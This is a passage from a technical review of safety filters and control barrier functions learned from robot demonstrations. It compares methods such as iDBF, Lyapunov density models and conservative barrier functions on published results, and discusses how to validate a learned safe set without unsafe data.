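Yang and Sibai plotted the labels that each method gave to the pendulum's states. The iDBF's negatives lay among the closely spaced safe demonstrations.

We can roughly estimate how many of these labels were wrong from how much one action can change the pendulum's angular speed, which must stay between $-0.3$ and $0.25$. Yang and Sibai's grid search used control values from $-5$ to 5, and a time step lasts 0.1 seconds, so one action can change the speed by up to 0.5. If the iDBF drew its candidates evenly from the same range, about 55% of them would leave a pendulum at rest near the middle within its limits and be wrongly labelled unsafe. The rest would take it outside the limits, so their labels would be correct. This may be why the iDBF did fairly well on the pendulum despite the overlap.

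The single integrator moves at most 0.1 units along each axis in one step, and the obstacle has a radius of 1, so only a state right beside the obstacle can produce a correct negative. All the demonstrations also have to pass close to the obstacle. By a rough count, each has at least 25 recorded states between 1 and 1.5 units from the obstacle's centre. A typical state in that ring has about 30 recorded safe states within 0.1 units, so the safe and unsafe labels there are thoroughly mixed.

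The ROCBF's labels did not overlap in this way, but the algorithm marked pendulum states near the origin as part of the boundary, even though the origin is the goal and the safest state. This is possibly because Yang and Sibai count the pendulum as having arrived once it is within 0.1 of the origin. If the recordings stop there, the data have a hole around the origin, and reverse nearest neighbours will treat the rim of the hole as an edge. Robey and colleagues had a similar problem with their ring of demonstrations.

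Something similar could explain the ROCBF's low success rate on the single integrator. Yang and Sibai report that the ROCBF outlined the obstacle correctly but rejected part of the area the demonstrator had visited. Each recorded path ends at its goal, and in the earlier example of eleven states on a line, the algorithm relabelled only the two end points. A filter that treats goals as unsafe would keep the robot away from them.

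Tayal and colleagues expect methods that depend so closely on the demonstrations to classify too little of the true safe set as safe. The single-integrator results fit that expectation, but the collisions in the car and quadrotor tests show that these methods can be unsafe as well as overcautious.

For the pendulum, ICL-CBF inferred the labels closest to the true ones. It labelled most of the failure set and the states that lead to it as unsafe.

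### Why did the iDBF do better in its own tests?

Part of the difference may come from how each group counted collisions. Castañeda and colleagues measured the share of time spent in collision, while Yang and Sibai measured the share of runs that collided. The iDBF's 0.28% in the room amounts to 14 time steps over 20 runs, so the share of runs with a collision could be anywhere from 5%, if all 14 steps were in one run, to 70%, if each was in a different run.

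The demonstrators also differed, which suggests an explanation that none of these papers tests directly. The room robot moved at random, so with the density threshold at half the average, its negatives would ideally come only from within about 3 centimetres of a wall or the obstacle, about 3% of the free area.

Yang and Sibai's robot, in contrast, heads for its goal at a constant speed until the filter slows it down. Suppose the action model represents the robot's velocity as a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 in each direction, and the candidate velocities range from $-1$ to 1. With the same threshold, at least 92% of the candidates count as unlikely, even in open space. These include velocities close to zero, which leave the robot almost where it was, so the algorithm labels a recorded safe state as unsafe. Where several demonstrations cross in different directions, fewer actions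 would count as unlikely, but stopping still would.

The room data were also crowded, so crowded data alone cannot explain the contrast. Random commands, however, would have produced few negatives in open space.

The corridor test counts against this explanation. A person drove the car with a purpose, so most other actions should have been rare, yet the iDBF still prevented most collisions. But the corridor data were sparse, so a mislabelled negative would seldom have coincided with another recording. Purposeful driving may therefore seriously impair the iDBF only when the recordings are also close together.

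A second comparison, by Tabbara and Sibai, partly supports this. A robot had to pass a round obstacle, and the demonstrator always headed for a goal. One version of the task used the robot's position and the other used overhead images. Tabbara and Sibai tested each filter with a controller that heads for the goal, one cloned from all the recorded runs, and one cloned from only the safe runs.

| Input | Controller | No filter: succeeded (%) | No filter: collided (%) | iDBF: succeeded (%) | iDBF: collided (%) |
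|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | Goal-seeking | not reported | not reported | 0 | 100 |
| Position | Cloned, all runs | 96.2 | 21.8 | 9.6 | 3.4 |
| Position | Cloned, safe runs | 93.6 | 6.4 | 7.8 | 0 |
| Images | Goal-seeking | not reported | not reported | 94 | 80 |
| Images | Cloned, all runs | 98 | 36 | 96 | 14 |
| Images | Cloned, safe runs | 92 | 22 | 98 | 10 |

The iDBF was nearly useless with positions, but with images it more than halved the cloned controllers' collisions, and they still reached the goal in at least 96% of runs. Tabbara and Sibai attribute the improvement to the greater distance between recordings in the image version. The demonstrator headed for a goal in both versions, so its behaviour alone cannot determine whether the iDBF works.

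The goal-seeking controller still collided in 80% of the image runs. A cloned controller imitates the recordings and so tends to stay near them, which makes filtering easier. But this does not explain the good results of Castañeda and colleagues, because their reference controllers also ignored obstacles.

Tabbara and Sibai's method had no collisions when it used positions and few when it used images, but it trained on recorded unsafe states. They got these by enlarging the obstacle during data collection, so early runs crossed ground that the final obstacle covers. With positions, an ordinary barrier function trained on the same labels did just as well. Sibai co-wrote both comparisons, so they are not independent evidence against the iDBF.

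More state variables did not reliably help. The quadrotor has six, but its 60 demonstrations began with the same sideways speed and almost the same height and tilt, so they probably stayed close together. Tabbara and Sibai also tested two simulated walking and swimming robots, with 11 and 8 state variables, that had to stay under a speed limit. On average, both broke the limit more often with the iDBF than without a filter, and crowding may not explain that result. None of these experiments changed only the demonstrator, for example by recording the same robot in the same room once with random commands and once with a goal.

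### How much do the thresholds matter?

ICL-CBF and the iDBF both depend on a threshold that the engineer has to choose. Yang and Sibai tried different values of their threshold, the constraint value $\delta$, on the single integrator and the car, and 0.6 consistently worked well. They could judge each value by counting collisions, but an engineer can't count occurrences of a hazard that nobody has defined.

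For the iDBF, Tabbara and Sibai varied the density threshold $\kappa$ and the network size on the walking robot (Hopper) and the swimming robot (Swimmer). The table gives the average cost over five controllers, where a cost of 1 means 20 time steps above the speed limit per run. In the last column, the result of every random action counts as unsafe.

| Robot and network | No filter | $\kappa = 0.1$ | $\kappa = 10^{-4}$ | $\kappa = 10^{-8}$ | All random actions |
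|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer, smaller | 1.49 | 4.38 | 5.32 | 5.78 | 6.92 |
| Swimmer, larger | 1.49 | 5.42 | 7.16 | 3.85 | 6.63 |
| Hopper, smaller | 0.74 | 2.00 | 2.50 | 1.30 | 1.02 |
| Hopper, larger | 0.74 | 0.77 | 1.11 | 1.22 | 1.90 |

No setting did better on average than using no filter. The best of the three thresholds also depended on the network. For the swimmer, it was 0.1 with the smaller network and $10^{-8}$ with the larger one, and for the hopper it was the other way round. A threshold tuned on one network could therefore make results worse on another.

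For the hopper with the smaller network, labelling the result of every random action unsafe led to fewer violations than selecting actions by their likelihood at any of the three thresholds, so the action model, which is meant to identify dangerous actions, made the filter less safe. The swimmer also earned more reward with the iDBF than without it, at every threshold and with both networks. The reward is for moving forward, so the filter was probably making the robot swim faster and therefore exceed the limit.

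## Can a safe set be learned without sampling negatives?

A filter that accepts what the demonstrator often did and rejects everything else can be trained on safe recordings alone, without generated negatives, but it also rejects safe states that the demonstrator never visited. Most methods meant to improve on this use recorded failures or a formula for the failure set, so they solve an easier problem. Some of them also generate states and lower the learned function's value there, which is close to negative sampling.

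### Density thresholds look only at the present step

A *density filter* estimates $p(x,u)$, how often state $x$ and action $u$ occur together in the demonstration data, and permits an action only if $p(x,u) \ge c$ for some threshold $c$. However, a permitted action can lead to a state where no action meets the threshold.

*Lyapunov Density Models* (Kang, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example of this. Suppose a robot starts at 0 on a number line, earns a reward for every step to the right, and plans three steps ahead. Seven moves each make up an eighth of the data: stepping right from 0, 1 and 2; stepping left from 0, −1 and −2; and standing still at −3. The remaining eighth comes from position 3, where the demonstrator tried 100 different actions equally often.

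With a threshold of one eighth, the planner finds three permitted steps to the right and takes the first. It is then trapped, because the data contain no step back from 1, and at 3 each action makes up only 1/800 of the data. Planning four steps ahead would avoid this trap, but Kang and colleagues show that a similar trap exists for any planning horizon.

### Lyapunov density models

Their solution, the *Lyapunov density model* (LDM), scores an action by the rarest step that the system will have to take afterwards:

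$$G(x_0,u_0) = \min_{u_1,u_2,\ldots}\;\max_{t \ge 0}\;\big[-\log p(x_t,u_t)\big].$$

The maximum selects the rarest step on a path, and the minimum selects the path whose rarest step is most common. The filter permits an action if $G \le -\log c$. In the example, stepping right scores $\log 800 \approx 6.7$ and stepping left scores $\log 8 \approx 2.1$, because the robot can stand still at −3 forever. If $G$ is exact, every permitted action leads to a state with another permitted action, so the system can always stay above the density threshold.

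An algorithm can compute $G$ by starting from $-\log p$ and repeatedly applying

$$G(x,u) \leftarrow \max\Big\{-\log p(x,u),\; \min_{u'} G(x',u')\Big\},$$

where $x'$ is the next state. This takes only recorded transitions, without failure labels or equations of motion.

Looking ahead helps with recordings that end just before an unavoidable crash. Castañeda and colleagues had to exclude these by hand. A density threshold accepts the final states of such a recording because the demonstrator visited them. An exact LDM rejects them because every continuation enters a crash state with zero density. But it also rejects the final states of a recording that stops while the car is moving along an open road, unless other recordings continue from there. Kang and colleagues often discount the future, which weakens both effects.

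The demonstrator's behaviour also affects how large a region an LDM accepts. Kang and colleagues computed an LDM for a system that spirals outwards unless a controller holds it back. The LDM kept most of the high-density region when the data came from a stabilising controller, but only a small area near the origin when the data came from random actions centred on zero.

Kang and colleagues then used LDMs to constrain a planner for a hopping robot, a lunar lander and a simulated patient's glucose control. The LDM constraint gave higher reward in all three tasks than a density threshold or an ensemble, with each method at its best threshold. The hopper fell over at the loosest threshold, reached the goal at a middle one and stood still at the strictest. They meant the constraint to keep the learned dynamics model reliable, and used the failure rate only as a proxy for leaving the distribution.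 An engineer without failure data would have to choose the threshold without knowing that rate.

The exact LDM needs no negatives, but the neural network version includes a penalty that keeps it from rating unfamiliar actions too favourably. The penalty comes from *conservative Q-learning*, a method for learning a policy from fixed data.

### Do conservative barrier functions still sample negatives?

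Tabbara and Sibai adapted the same penalty for barrier functions. Their *conservative control barrier function* (CCBF) needs recorded states with both safe and unsafe labels, and a dynamics model, which can be learned. From each safe state, the algorithm samples random actions and predicts the next states $x'_v$. It then adds the following term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_c = \frac{w_c}{N_s}\sum_{x \text{ safe}} T \ln \sum_v e^{B(x'_v)/T}.$$

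The expression after the first sum is a smooth maximum, and the temperature $T$ controls its smoothness. The term lowers $B$ at the sampled states without labelling them unsafe. Tabbara and Sibai present this as an alternative to the iDBF's hard labels.

The derivative pushes $B$ down at each sampled state, with a share $e^{B(x'_v)/T}/\sum_j e^{B(x'_j)/T}$ of a total push of $w_c$. Let $q(x)$ be the density of the sampled states, weighted by these shares. If only this term and the safe-state term act, $B$ rises towards $\epsilon_s$ where $w_s\,p(x) > w_c\,q(x)$ and falls elsewhere. The method is therefore a form of negative sampling, because ordinary negatives follow the same rule with $w_u$ in place of $w_c$.

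Unlike a hard label, the push has no target value at which it stops, and it concentrates on states where the function's value is still high. With $T=0.7$ and two sampled states at 0.2 and −2, the lower one receives only about 4% of the push.

The weights may matter more than the softness. For navigation using positions, Tabbara and Sibai set $w_s=1$, $w_c=0.5$ and $w_u=1.2$. One step rarely leaves a densely recorded area, so $p$ and $q$ are nearly equal there. The rule accepts the area under the conservative term, because 1 exceeds 0.5, but rejects it when the same samples count as negatives, because 1.2 exceeds 1. This could partly explain why the iDBF was nearly useless on that task.

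Tabbara and Sibai also trained a barrier function on the same labels without the conservative term. In the image-based task, adding the term reduced the average collision rate from 14.0% to 1.3% and raised the success rate from 60.0% to 79.3%. For the swimming robot, the average penalty for exceeding the speed limit fell from 2.34 to 0.59, compared with 1.49 without a filter. For the hopper, it fell from 0.39 to 0.31. The term therefore improved results when used with real unsafe labels, but no experiment tested whether it could replace them by using it with safe data alone. The filter is also not guaranteed to keep the system safe or in distribution.

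### Carrying danger back through recorded data

V-OCBF, the method of Tayal and colleagues, starts from a known function $\ell(x)$ that is negative in the failure set and positive outside it, such as the distance to an obstacle. It learns from recorded transitions using

$$B(x) = \min\Big\{\ell(x),\; \max_u B(x')\Big\}.$$

If a car in the data hits a wall, $\ell$ is negative at the impact, and this equation carries the negative value back to earlier states. The negative value stops spreading at a state where another action, such as braking, avoids the crash. An LDM accounts for future rarity in the same way that this equation accounts for future failure. In training, a discount factor prevents trivial solutions, such as a constant function with a very low value.

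The data do not show what unrecorded actions would do, so V-OCBF replaces the maximum with an *expectile*, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state lead to a value of 1 and the other half to −1. The expectile is then $2\tau-1$, where $\tau$ is a setting between 0 and 1. At $\tau=0.5$ this is the ordinary average, 0, and at $\tau=0.9$ it is 0.8, close to the value of the better actions.

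With only safe recordings, there would be no negative values to carry back, so the function would be positive at every recorded state and could become negative only where the network extrapolates. For a hazard such as tailgating, the engineer could not write down $\ell$. The vehicle experiment avoided both problems because Tayal and colleagues knew where the obstacle was and recorded random steering from 1,500 starting states spread over the whole area.

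They expect earlier barrier methods, including CCBFs, to accept too little safe space, partly because these methods do not model how a system moves towards failure. The table shows their results when each filter corrected the same cloned controller. The last column gives the share of starting states from which test runs stayed safe, so it does not directly measure how much safe space a filter rejects.

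| Method | Safe runs (%) | Safe starting states (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 48.92 | 42.51 |
| Robey and colleagues' loss | 92.48 | 81.92 |
| iDBF | 92.87 | 83.32 |
| CCBF | 93.56 | 90.94 |
| V-OCBF | 98.28 | 92.57 |

V-OCBF was the safest, but the table gives little support to the claim that CCBFs greatly underestimate the safe region, because the gap in the last column is only 1.6 percentage points. Favouring the better of the recorded actions explains only part of the improvement, since V-OCBF kept 96.53% of runs safe even with the ordinary average. The known failure function and the backward recursion probably account for most of the rest.

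The best $\tau$ also depends on the system. The vehicle was safest at 0.99, but on the hopper, raising $\tau$ from 0.9 to 0.99 increased the cost from zero to 0.27 and reduced the reward from 770 to 527. Tayal and colleagues attribute this to lucky outcomes in noisy data, which are mistaken for the results of good actions when $\tau$ is high. They also acknowledge that the filter has no formal guarantee, because the network and the learned dynamics contain errors.

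### Labelling the moments before a crash

When recordings contain crashes, an engineer still has to decide which earlier states were already unsafe. Yu and colleagues label the collision unsafe and leave the preceding nine readings unlabelled. Their algorithm first trains on the labelled data. Then, for each unlabelled state, it looks for the best action it can find. It labels the state safe if that action leads to a state that the barrier function accepts and a second network classifies as familiar, and unsafe otherwise.

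Suppose a car drives into a wall at 20 metres per second, and its position is recorded every 0.2 seconds. The nine unlabelled readings lie between 4 and 36 metres from the wall. With the brakes from the earlier examples, the car could still have stopped from 28, 32 or 36 metres, so three readings should be labelled safe and six unsafe. But if the data contain little hard braking, the state after braking is unlike the data, and the algorithm may label all nine unsafe. The method therefore needs data with some varied behaviour, as well as labelled collisions and a dynamics model.

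### Treating a model's uncertainty as failure

Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, apply a similar backward recursion inside a *world model*, a network that compresses camera images into latent states and predicts how actions change them. These predictions can be badly wrong in situations missing from its training data. When a simulated car drove into a failure region that the data did not cover, for example, the model predicted that the car would jump to a safe place.

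To detect such errors, Seo and colleagues train several networks to predict the next latent state as a bell curve. They then measure the disagreement $d$ as the entropy, or spread, of the combined predictions minus the average entropy of the individual ones. If all the networks predict the same wide curve, $d$ is zero, because the outcome is random but the networks agree on how random it is. If they predict narrow curves in different places, $d$ is large. The filter then replaces the failure function with

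$$\min\{\ell(z),\; \kappa(\epsilon-d)\},$$

where $z$ is the latent state, $\kappa$ is a positive scale factor and $\epsilon$ is the threshold. Disagreement above $\epsilon$ counts as a failure, and the recursion also rejects earlier states from which the system cannot avoid it. Because training uses imagined transitions, this too resembles negative sampling, but the networks' disagreement determines which transitions count as unsafe.

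Seo and colleagues set $\epsilon$ from familiar data alone, using a method called *conformal prediction*. For each held-out recording, they find a level that all but a chosen fraction of its steps stay below. With 99 recordings and a permitted error rate of 5%, $\epsilon$ is the 95th smallest of these levels. A new recording from the same distribution then has at least a 95% chance of having all but that fraction of its steps stay below $\epsilon$. This limits false alarms on familiar behaviour but does not limit how many failures the filter misses.

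In one experiment, Seo and colleagues trained only on safe data, using 1,000 trajectories of a car that moved at a constant 1 metre per second and had to stay within 0.6 metres of a centre line. The car's tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres, so if it is on the centre line and pointing straight at the boundary, it cannot avoid crossing it. They compared the learned safe set with one calculated from the true dynamics.

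| Measure of unfamiliarity | Unsafe states accepted | Safe states rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement, calibrated threshold | 5% | 7% |
| Disagreement, threshold raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% |
| Disagreement, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% |
| Density of latent states and actions | 13% | 2% |
| Density of latent states alone | 44% | 1% |

This is good evidence that an uncertainty filter can recover a safe set from safe data when unfamiliar states are also dangerous. The result depends heavily on the threshold, since raising it by 0.3 increased false acceptances more than tenfold. Using latent-space density alone worked badly because the world model can turn an unfamiliar situation into a familiar-looking prediction. Seo and colleagues warn that predictions can also be wrong in familiar situations, where the networks may agree on the same error.

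### Using recorded images as temporary failures

*AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo et al., 2025) lets the user decide after training what counts as a failure. During training, the algorithm repeatedly picks a random image from the recordings, treats situations similar to it as failures, and learns how to avoid them. When the robot is running, the user supplies an image of the outcome to avoid, and the filter uses that image instead.

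This avoids mislabelling because no training image is permanently treated as unsafe. But the engineer has to teach the system which differences between images matter. In a simulated car test, Agrawal and colleagues used the true positions to train a network that measures similarity. The resulting filter had 94.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and unsafe states), compared with 75.5% when it used the world model's raw latent states. A filter trained for one fixed obstacle reached 96.5%.

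Users of a real robot arm that swept small objects across a table could choose which area to keep clear. Objects can lie harmlessly in any area during data collection, so the recordings could include states that a user would later count as failures. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the filter can adapt only to the kinds of constraints seen in training. If no demonstrator tailgated, showing the filter an image of two cars too close together might not help.

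### What does rejecting everything unfamiliar cost?

For the robot on a line, a filter that accepts only demonstrated states rejects a third of the true safe set, about as much as negatives placed at the edge of the data do. But an engineer can use explicit negatives to add knowledge missing from the recordings, such as the separation rule in Robey and colleagues' aircraft experiment, without rejecting other unfamiliar states.

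A density threshold never rejects the most visited states, whereas a classifier trained with generated negatives can reject them if the negatives there outweigh the safe data. But density thresholds can reject states just because they are rare. If a demonstrator recovers from a skid in one run out of a thousand, a density threshold may reject the recovery, while a classifier trained with negatives can accept it as long as few negatives fall nearby.

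Seo and colleagues used a simulated robot arm to measure how much performance is lost in practice when a filter is trained only on successes. The arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The other filters in the table used recordings of both successes and failures.

| Filter | Succeeded (%) | Failed (%) | Ran out of time (%) | Actions overridden (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
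| None | 58 | 41 | 1 | 0 |
| Trained on successes only | 71 | 28 | 1 | 13.5 |
| Known failures only | 68 | 30 | 1 | 7.2 |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72 | 20 | 8 | 37.7 |
| Known failures and total variance | 54 | 18 | 28 | 50.9 |

The filter trained on successes did about as well as the one that used known failures but ignored uncertainty. Combining both kinds of information reduced failures further but led to many more interventions. The last filter also counted ordinary randomness as unfamiliarity. It had the fewest failures, but it overrode half of the robot's actions, and the robot completed the task less often than it did with no filter.

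## How can the learned boundary be checked without unsafe data?

Researchers could count collisions in most of the experiments described so far because they knew where the failures were. An engineer who has only safe recordings cannot do this. Holding back some recordings for testing shows how often the learned function rejects the kinds of safe states that the demonstrator visits, but not how many unsafe states it accepts. To measure that, the engineer needs truly unsafe test states or a simulator that contains the hazard.

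### What held-out demonstrations measure

Suppose an engineer trains the function on 4,500 of the room robot's 5,000 runs and tests it on the other 500. If the function rejects 2% of the readings in the test runs, its false rejection rate is about 2% for states like the demonstrator's. The engineer has to hold back whole runs because consecutive readings are so similar that a single held-back reading would have near-copies in the training data.

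Khan and Madden (2013), in *One-Class Classification*, explain that this limit applies to any classifier trained on one class, such as a fault detector built only from data on a machine's normal operation. Examples of that class show how often the classifier wrongly rejects them, but not how often it wrongly accepts anything else, so a function that accepts every state would get a perfect score on them.

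### Two worlds with the same demonstrations

Better statistical methods cannot remove this limit. Suppose a robot on a line operates between $-2$ and 2, and the demonstrator always turns back at $-1$ and 1 because the task ends there. The robot might be safe between $-1.5$ and 1.5 (world A) or only between $-1.1$ and 1.1 (world B). The demonstrator behaves identically in both worlds, so the recordings have the same distribution.

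Now suppose the learned safe set runs from $-1.4$ to 1.4. In world A it contains no unsafe states. In world B the unsafe states have a total length of 1.8, and the function accepts 0.6 of it, so its false acceptance rate is one third. Let $\hat e$ be any estimate of this rate calculated from the recordings. Whatever its value,

$$|\hat e - 0| + \left|\hat e - \tfrac13\right| \ge \tfrac13 .$$

Because $\hat e$ has the same distribution in both worlds, its average error must be at least one sixth, or about 17 percentage points, in one of them, even with ten million more recorded runs.

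The argument holds only if the demonstrator would behave the same way in both worlds. The room robot would have behaved differently, because it moved at random and would have used any extra space. The engineer can therefore tell the worlds apart by making an assumption about the demonstrator, but needs a reason beyond the recordings to believe it.

Fang and Li (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, prove several impossibility theorems for the related problem of recognising inputs from classes absent from the training data. They also find that some of the theorems' conditions may not hold in practice, and work out when learning is possible in some practical cases. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (2025) shows that such detection is often learnable if the amount of data required may vary from case to case, even when no single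 amount is enough for all of them. These more positive results are about detecting unfamiliar inputs, which are not necessarily unsafe. For example, a detector that flags every position beyond 1 recognises unfamiliar states perfectly in both worlds, but some of those states are safe.

### Testing on generated negatives

An engineer could hold back some of the generated negatives and count how many the function rejects, but this only measures agreement with the algorithm that placed them. In the earlier example with easy negatives between 5 and 10, the function that accepts everything up to 4.9 would get a perfect score. If the negatives were between 1.1 and 1.3, a function that rejects them all would also get a perfect score, while one that had learned the true boundary of 1.5 would score zero.

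Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, measured how much easy negatives inflate test scores. They trained three kinds of classifier on 16 data sets, using 11 ways of generating outliers, and tested each classifier on every kind of generated outlier and on genuine ones. They scored the classifiers by a correlation between predicted and true labels, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. The average score was 0.65 when the test outliers were drawn uniformly from a box, but 0.21 when they were genuine.

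Some generated outliers were about as hard to detect as the genuine ones, but an engineer without genuine outliers cannot tell which. Outliers drawn from the far tails of a bell curve were the easiest to detect, with an average test score of 0.68, but they were among the worst to train on, and classifiers trained on them averaged 0.11. Steinbuss and Böhm suggest testing on several kinds of generated outlier, which can at least show when a classifier recognises only one kind.

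Generated negatives can still help an engineer choose between models. In *Visual Anomaly Synthesis for Model Selection Under Data Scarcity*, Pröll, Kraxner and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to add defects of four severities to photographs of undamaged products. They chose the detector that best ranked the edited images above undamaged ones, then compared its score on real defects with the best available detector's score. On a scale from 0 to 1, the chosen detector scored an average of 0.016 lower when they used only the mildest defects to choose it, and 0.024 to 0.025 lower when they used any one of the more severe levels. Using the same detector for every product gave a shortfall of 0.029, even though they had picked that detector using real defects.

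Pröll and colleagues also applied the method to a hydroelectric turbine for which they had no matching images of real damage. The detectors recognised the most severe artificial defects almost perfectly, but the researchers acknowledge that only real defects can show whether the detectors work in service. An engineer learning a safe set must also decide where to put the boundary, which a good ranking does not determine.

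Khan and Madden describe another legitimate use for negatives spread uniformly over a known region, which is to estimate the size of the learned safe set from the fraction that the function accepts. If the function accepts 40% of random positions in the 100-square-metre room, its safe set covers about 40 square metres. This check shows whether the function accepts almost everything or almost nothing, without assuming that the random positions are unsafe.

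### Withholding a region and changing the settings

To test for excessive rejection, the engineer can remove every recording that enters some region, retrain, and count how many of the removed states the function now rejects. These states are known to be safe, so every rejection is an error. Suppose the engineer removes the data above 0.5 on the line, places negatives 0.1 units beyond the remaining data, and the boundary falls halfway between. The function then accepts positions up to 0.55 and rejects 90% of the removed states. Testing on a random sample of held-out states instead would have shown almost no errors.

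The same test works with tasks. An engineer with recordings of ten errands can train on nine and test on the tenth. The result predicts other false rejections only if the withheld region or task resembles the safe situations missing from the original data. The test also favours permissive functions, since a function that accepts everything never rejects a withheld state.

Changing the settings shows how much the boundary depends on the engineer's choices. If the margins are equal and the function falls in a straight line between the data and the negatives, placing the nearest negatives at 1.1, 1.5, 2 and 3 puts the boundary at 1.05, 1.25, 1.5 and 2 respectively. All four functions fit the demonstrations and their own negatives perfectly, so the engineer should treat the label of any position between 1.05 and 2 as undecided by the data.

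Held-out demonstrations can rule out some settings that are too strict, such as the class weights that made the earlier classifier reject the middle of the demonstrated interval. They cannot rule out settings that are too permissive. Agreement between settings is also weak evidence of safety, because all the resulting functions may share the same wrong labels.

### Checking the function between samples

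After training, the engineer can check the covering condition, which keeps the function negative between the samples in a layer. In their work on hybrid systems, Lindemann and colleagues use a separate Lipschitz constant around each negative sample, so a steep slope elsewhere does not make this part of the check fail. A function that passes has learned its labels properly, but the labels may be wrong. With negative samples between 1.1 and 1.3, for example, the same function passes in both worlds.

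*Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proposes measuring a barrier function's *validity* (the share of states where it meets the barrier conditions) and its *coverage* (the share of the state space where it is usable). Both are necessary because a function that accepts no states can be valid everywhere but useless. One validity condition requires the function to be negative on known unsafe states. If no unsafe states are known, a function that equals 1 everywhere has perfect validity and full coverage.

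### Simulating what happens next

A simulator can supply the missing outcomes if the engineer knows the dynamics and the failure set. Knowing the failure set also makes some tests unnecessary. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, 2026) defines the learned function as a known constraint, such as the distance to an obstacle, minus a correction that cannot be negative. The function therefore never accepts a state inside a represented obstacle, however inaccurate the correction is. The engineer still has to test whether it rejects states outside the obstacle from which a collision is unavoidable.

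Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2026), in *VertexCBF*, test for these by simulation. They draw about half their starting states from inside the learned safe set and half from outside, then always take the action that raises the barrier function fastest. The *false-safe rate* is the share of accepted starting states from which the system fails, and the *false-unsafe rate* is the share of rejected ones from which it stays safe. They also calculate the *effective safe volume*,

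$$\eta = (\text{share of the state space accepted}) \times (1-\text{false-safe rate}).$$

On 15 simulated systems, their method's average false-safe rate never exceeded 1.17%. For a quadrotor with 13 state variables, the false-safe rate was 1.07%, the false-unsafe rate 10.1% and the effective safe volume 0.91.

A low false-unsafe rate does not prove that a function accepts most of the true safe set. On a model of a four-legged robot's body, one competing method accepted no states as safe, yet its false-unsafe rate was 0.00%. Safe states existed, because the method of Derajić and colleagues found an effective safe volume of 0.07 on the same system. The competing function had no useful gradient to guide the simulated robot to safety. The test measures how well the actions that a function ranks highest work, so a better controller might save some of the states that the test counts as unsafe.

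These simulations also do not test the safety filter as an engineer would deploy it, because the filter follows another controller's commands until it has to intervene. The engineer should therefore also simulate the filter with the controllers it will correct. Both kinds of simulation must run long enough to reach a failure. The car travelling at 20 metres per second, 24.5 metres from a wall, hits the wall after about 2.1 seconds of full braking, so a two-second simulation would count its starting state as safe. A longer simulation does not help with a hazard such as tailgating, because the simulator has no rule for recognising the failure.

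### How many unsafe test states are enough?

Even a small collection of truly unsafe states is valuable if the engineer reserves it for testing. Let $p$ be the false acceptance rate, here the share of truly unsafe states that the function accepts. The probability that it accepts none of $n$ independent unsafe states is $(1-p)^n$. To show with 95% confidence that $p$ is below 1%, this probability must be at most 5% when $p = 0.01$:

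$$0.99^n \le 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1 .$$

The engineer therefore needs to test 299 unsafe states with no false acceptances. If the function accepts one of them, the engineer needs 473 states with at most one false acceptance in total. Showing that the false-acceptance rate is below 0.1% requires 2,995 states with none.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends a simple version of this calculation to surgeons who have not yet seen a particular complication. If an event has not occurred in $n$ cases, the upper 95% limit on its probability is about $3/n$, provided $n$ is more than 30. The same reasoning applies to tests on real machines. Derajić and colleagues recorded no collisions in ten trials of their filter on a mobile robot with pedestrians. With the exact formula,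 the upper 95% limit on the collision rate is still 26%.

The test states must be independent, and 300 camera frames from one crash are closer to one test than to 300. They must also represent the unsafe states that matter. Suppose 5% of the test states are close to the true boundary, and the function accepts 10% of those and rejects all the others. Its overall false acceptance rate is 0.5%, so it meets the 1% target while missing a tenth of the hardest cases. To check the 1% limit separately near the boundary, an engineer needs 299 test states from that region.

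Using the test states to retrain the function or choose its threshold also invalidates the calculation, because the function has then adapted to them.

### Choosing a safety margin

An engineer who has some unsafe labels can use them to decide how far inside the learned boundary the filter should operate. Vamsi, Zinage and colleagues (2026) do this for a simulated racing car in *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance*. They label a state safe if at least one of 22 emergency manoeuvres, simulated with a learned model of the car, avoids a collision for 1.5 seconds. Of the states outside the obstacle, 2.6% are labelled unsafe, and this share rises with speed, from 0.34% below 1 metre per second to 4.37% above 4 metres per second.

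The filter then requires $B(x) \ge \eta$ instead of $B(x) \ge 0$, where $\eta$ is now a margin. They chose $\eta$ by measuring the share of held-out unsafe states that the function still accepted.

| Margin $\eta$ | Unsafe states accepted, obstacle | Unsafe states accepted, wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.70% | 1.81% |
| 0.1 | 0.076% | 0.038% |
| 0.2 | 0.00% | 0.00% |

The chosen margin was 0.2, the smallest tested value with no false acceptances. A nonzero false-acceptance rate as low as 0.038% means that at least about 2,600 unsafe wall states were tested, since at least one must have been accepted. If those states were independent and the margin had been fixed in advance, seeing no errors would put the upper 95% confidence limit on the false-acceptance rate at about 0.12%. Because the same states were used to choose the margin, the engineer would need a fresh set to claim that limit. Errors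 in the learned car model could also make some of the labels wrong.

In 200 new track layouts at 4 metres per second, the filtered car never collided or left the track, whereas the planner alone had 12 unsafe runs. By the rule of three, the filtered car's rate of unsafe runs could still be up to 1.5%. It also stalled in 31 runs, compared with 20 for the planner alone. Vamsi and colleagues acknowledge that their method still requires labelled states, so it reduces but doesn't remove the need for prior safety knowledge.

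### When safe and unsafe actions look alike

Changing the margin cannot help if the function's input leaves out the information that makes a state dangerous. For a filter that uses camera images, the engineer also has to check whether the compressed latent states keep safe and unsafe situations apart. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) proposes a way to measure this using recorded actions with known outcomes. The method groups similar pairs of latent state and action into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe actions that lie in a cell with at least one unsafe action.

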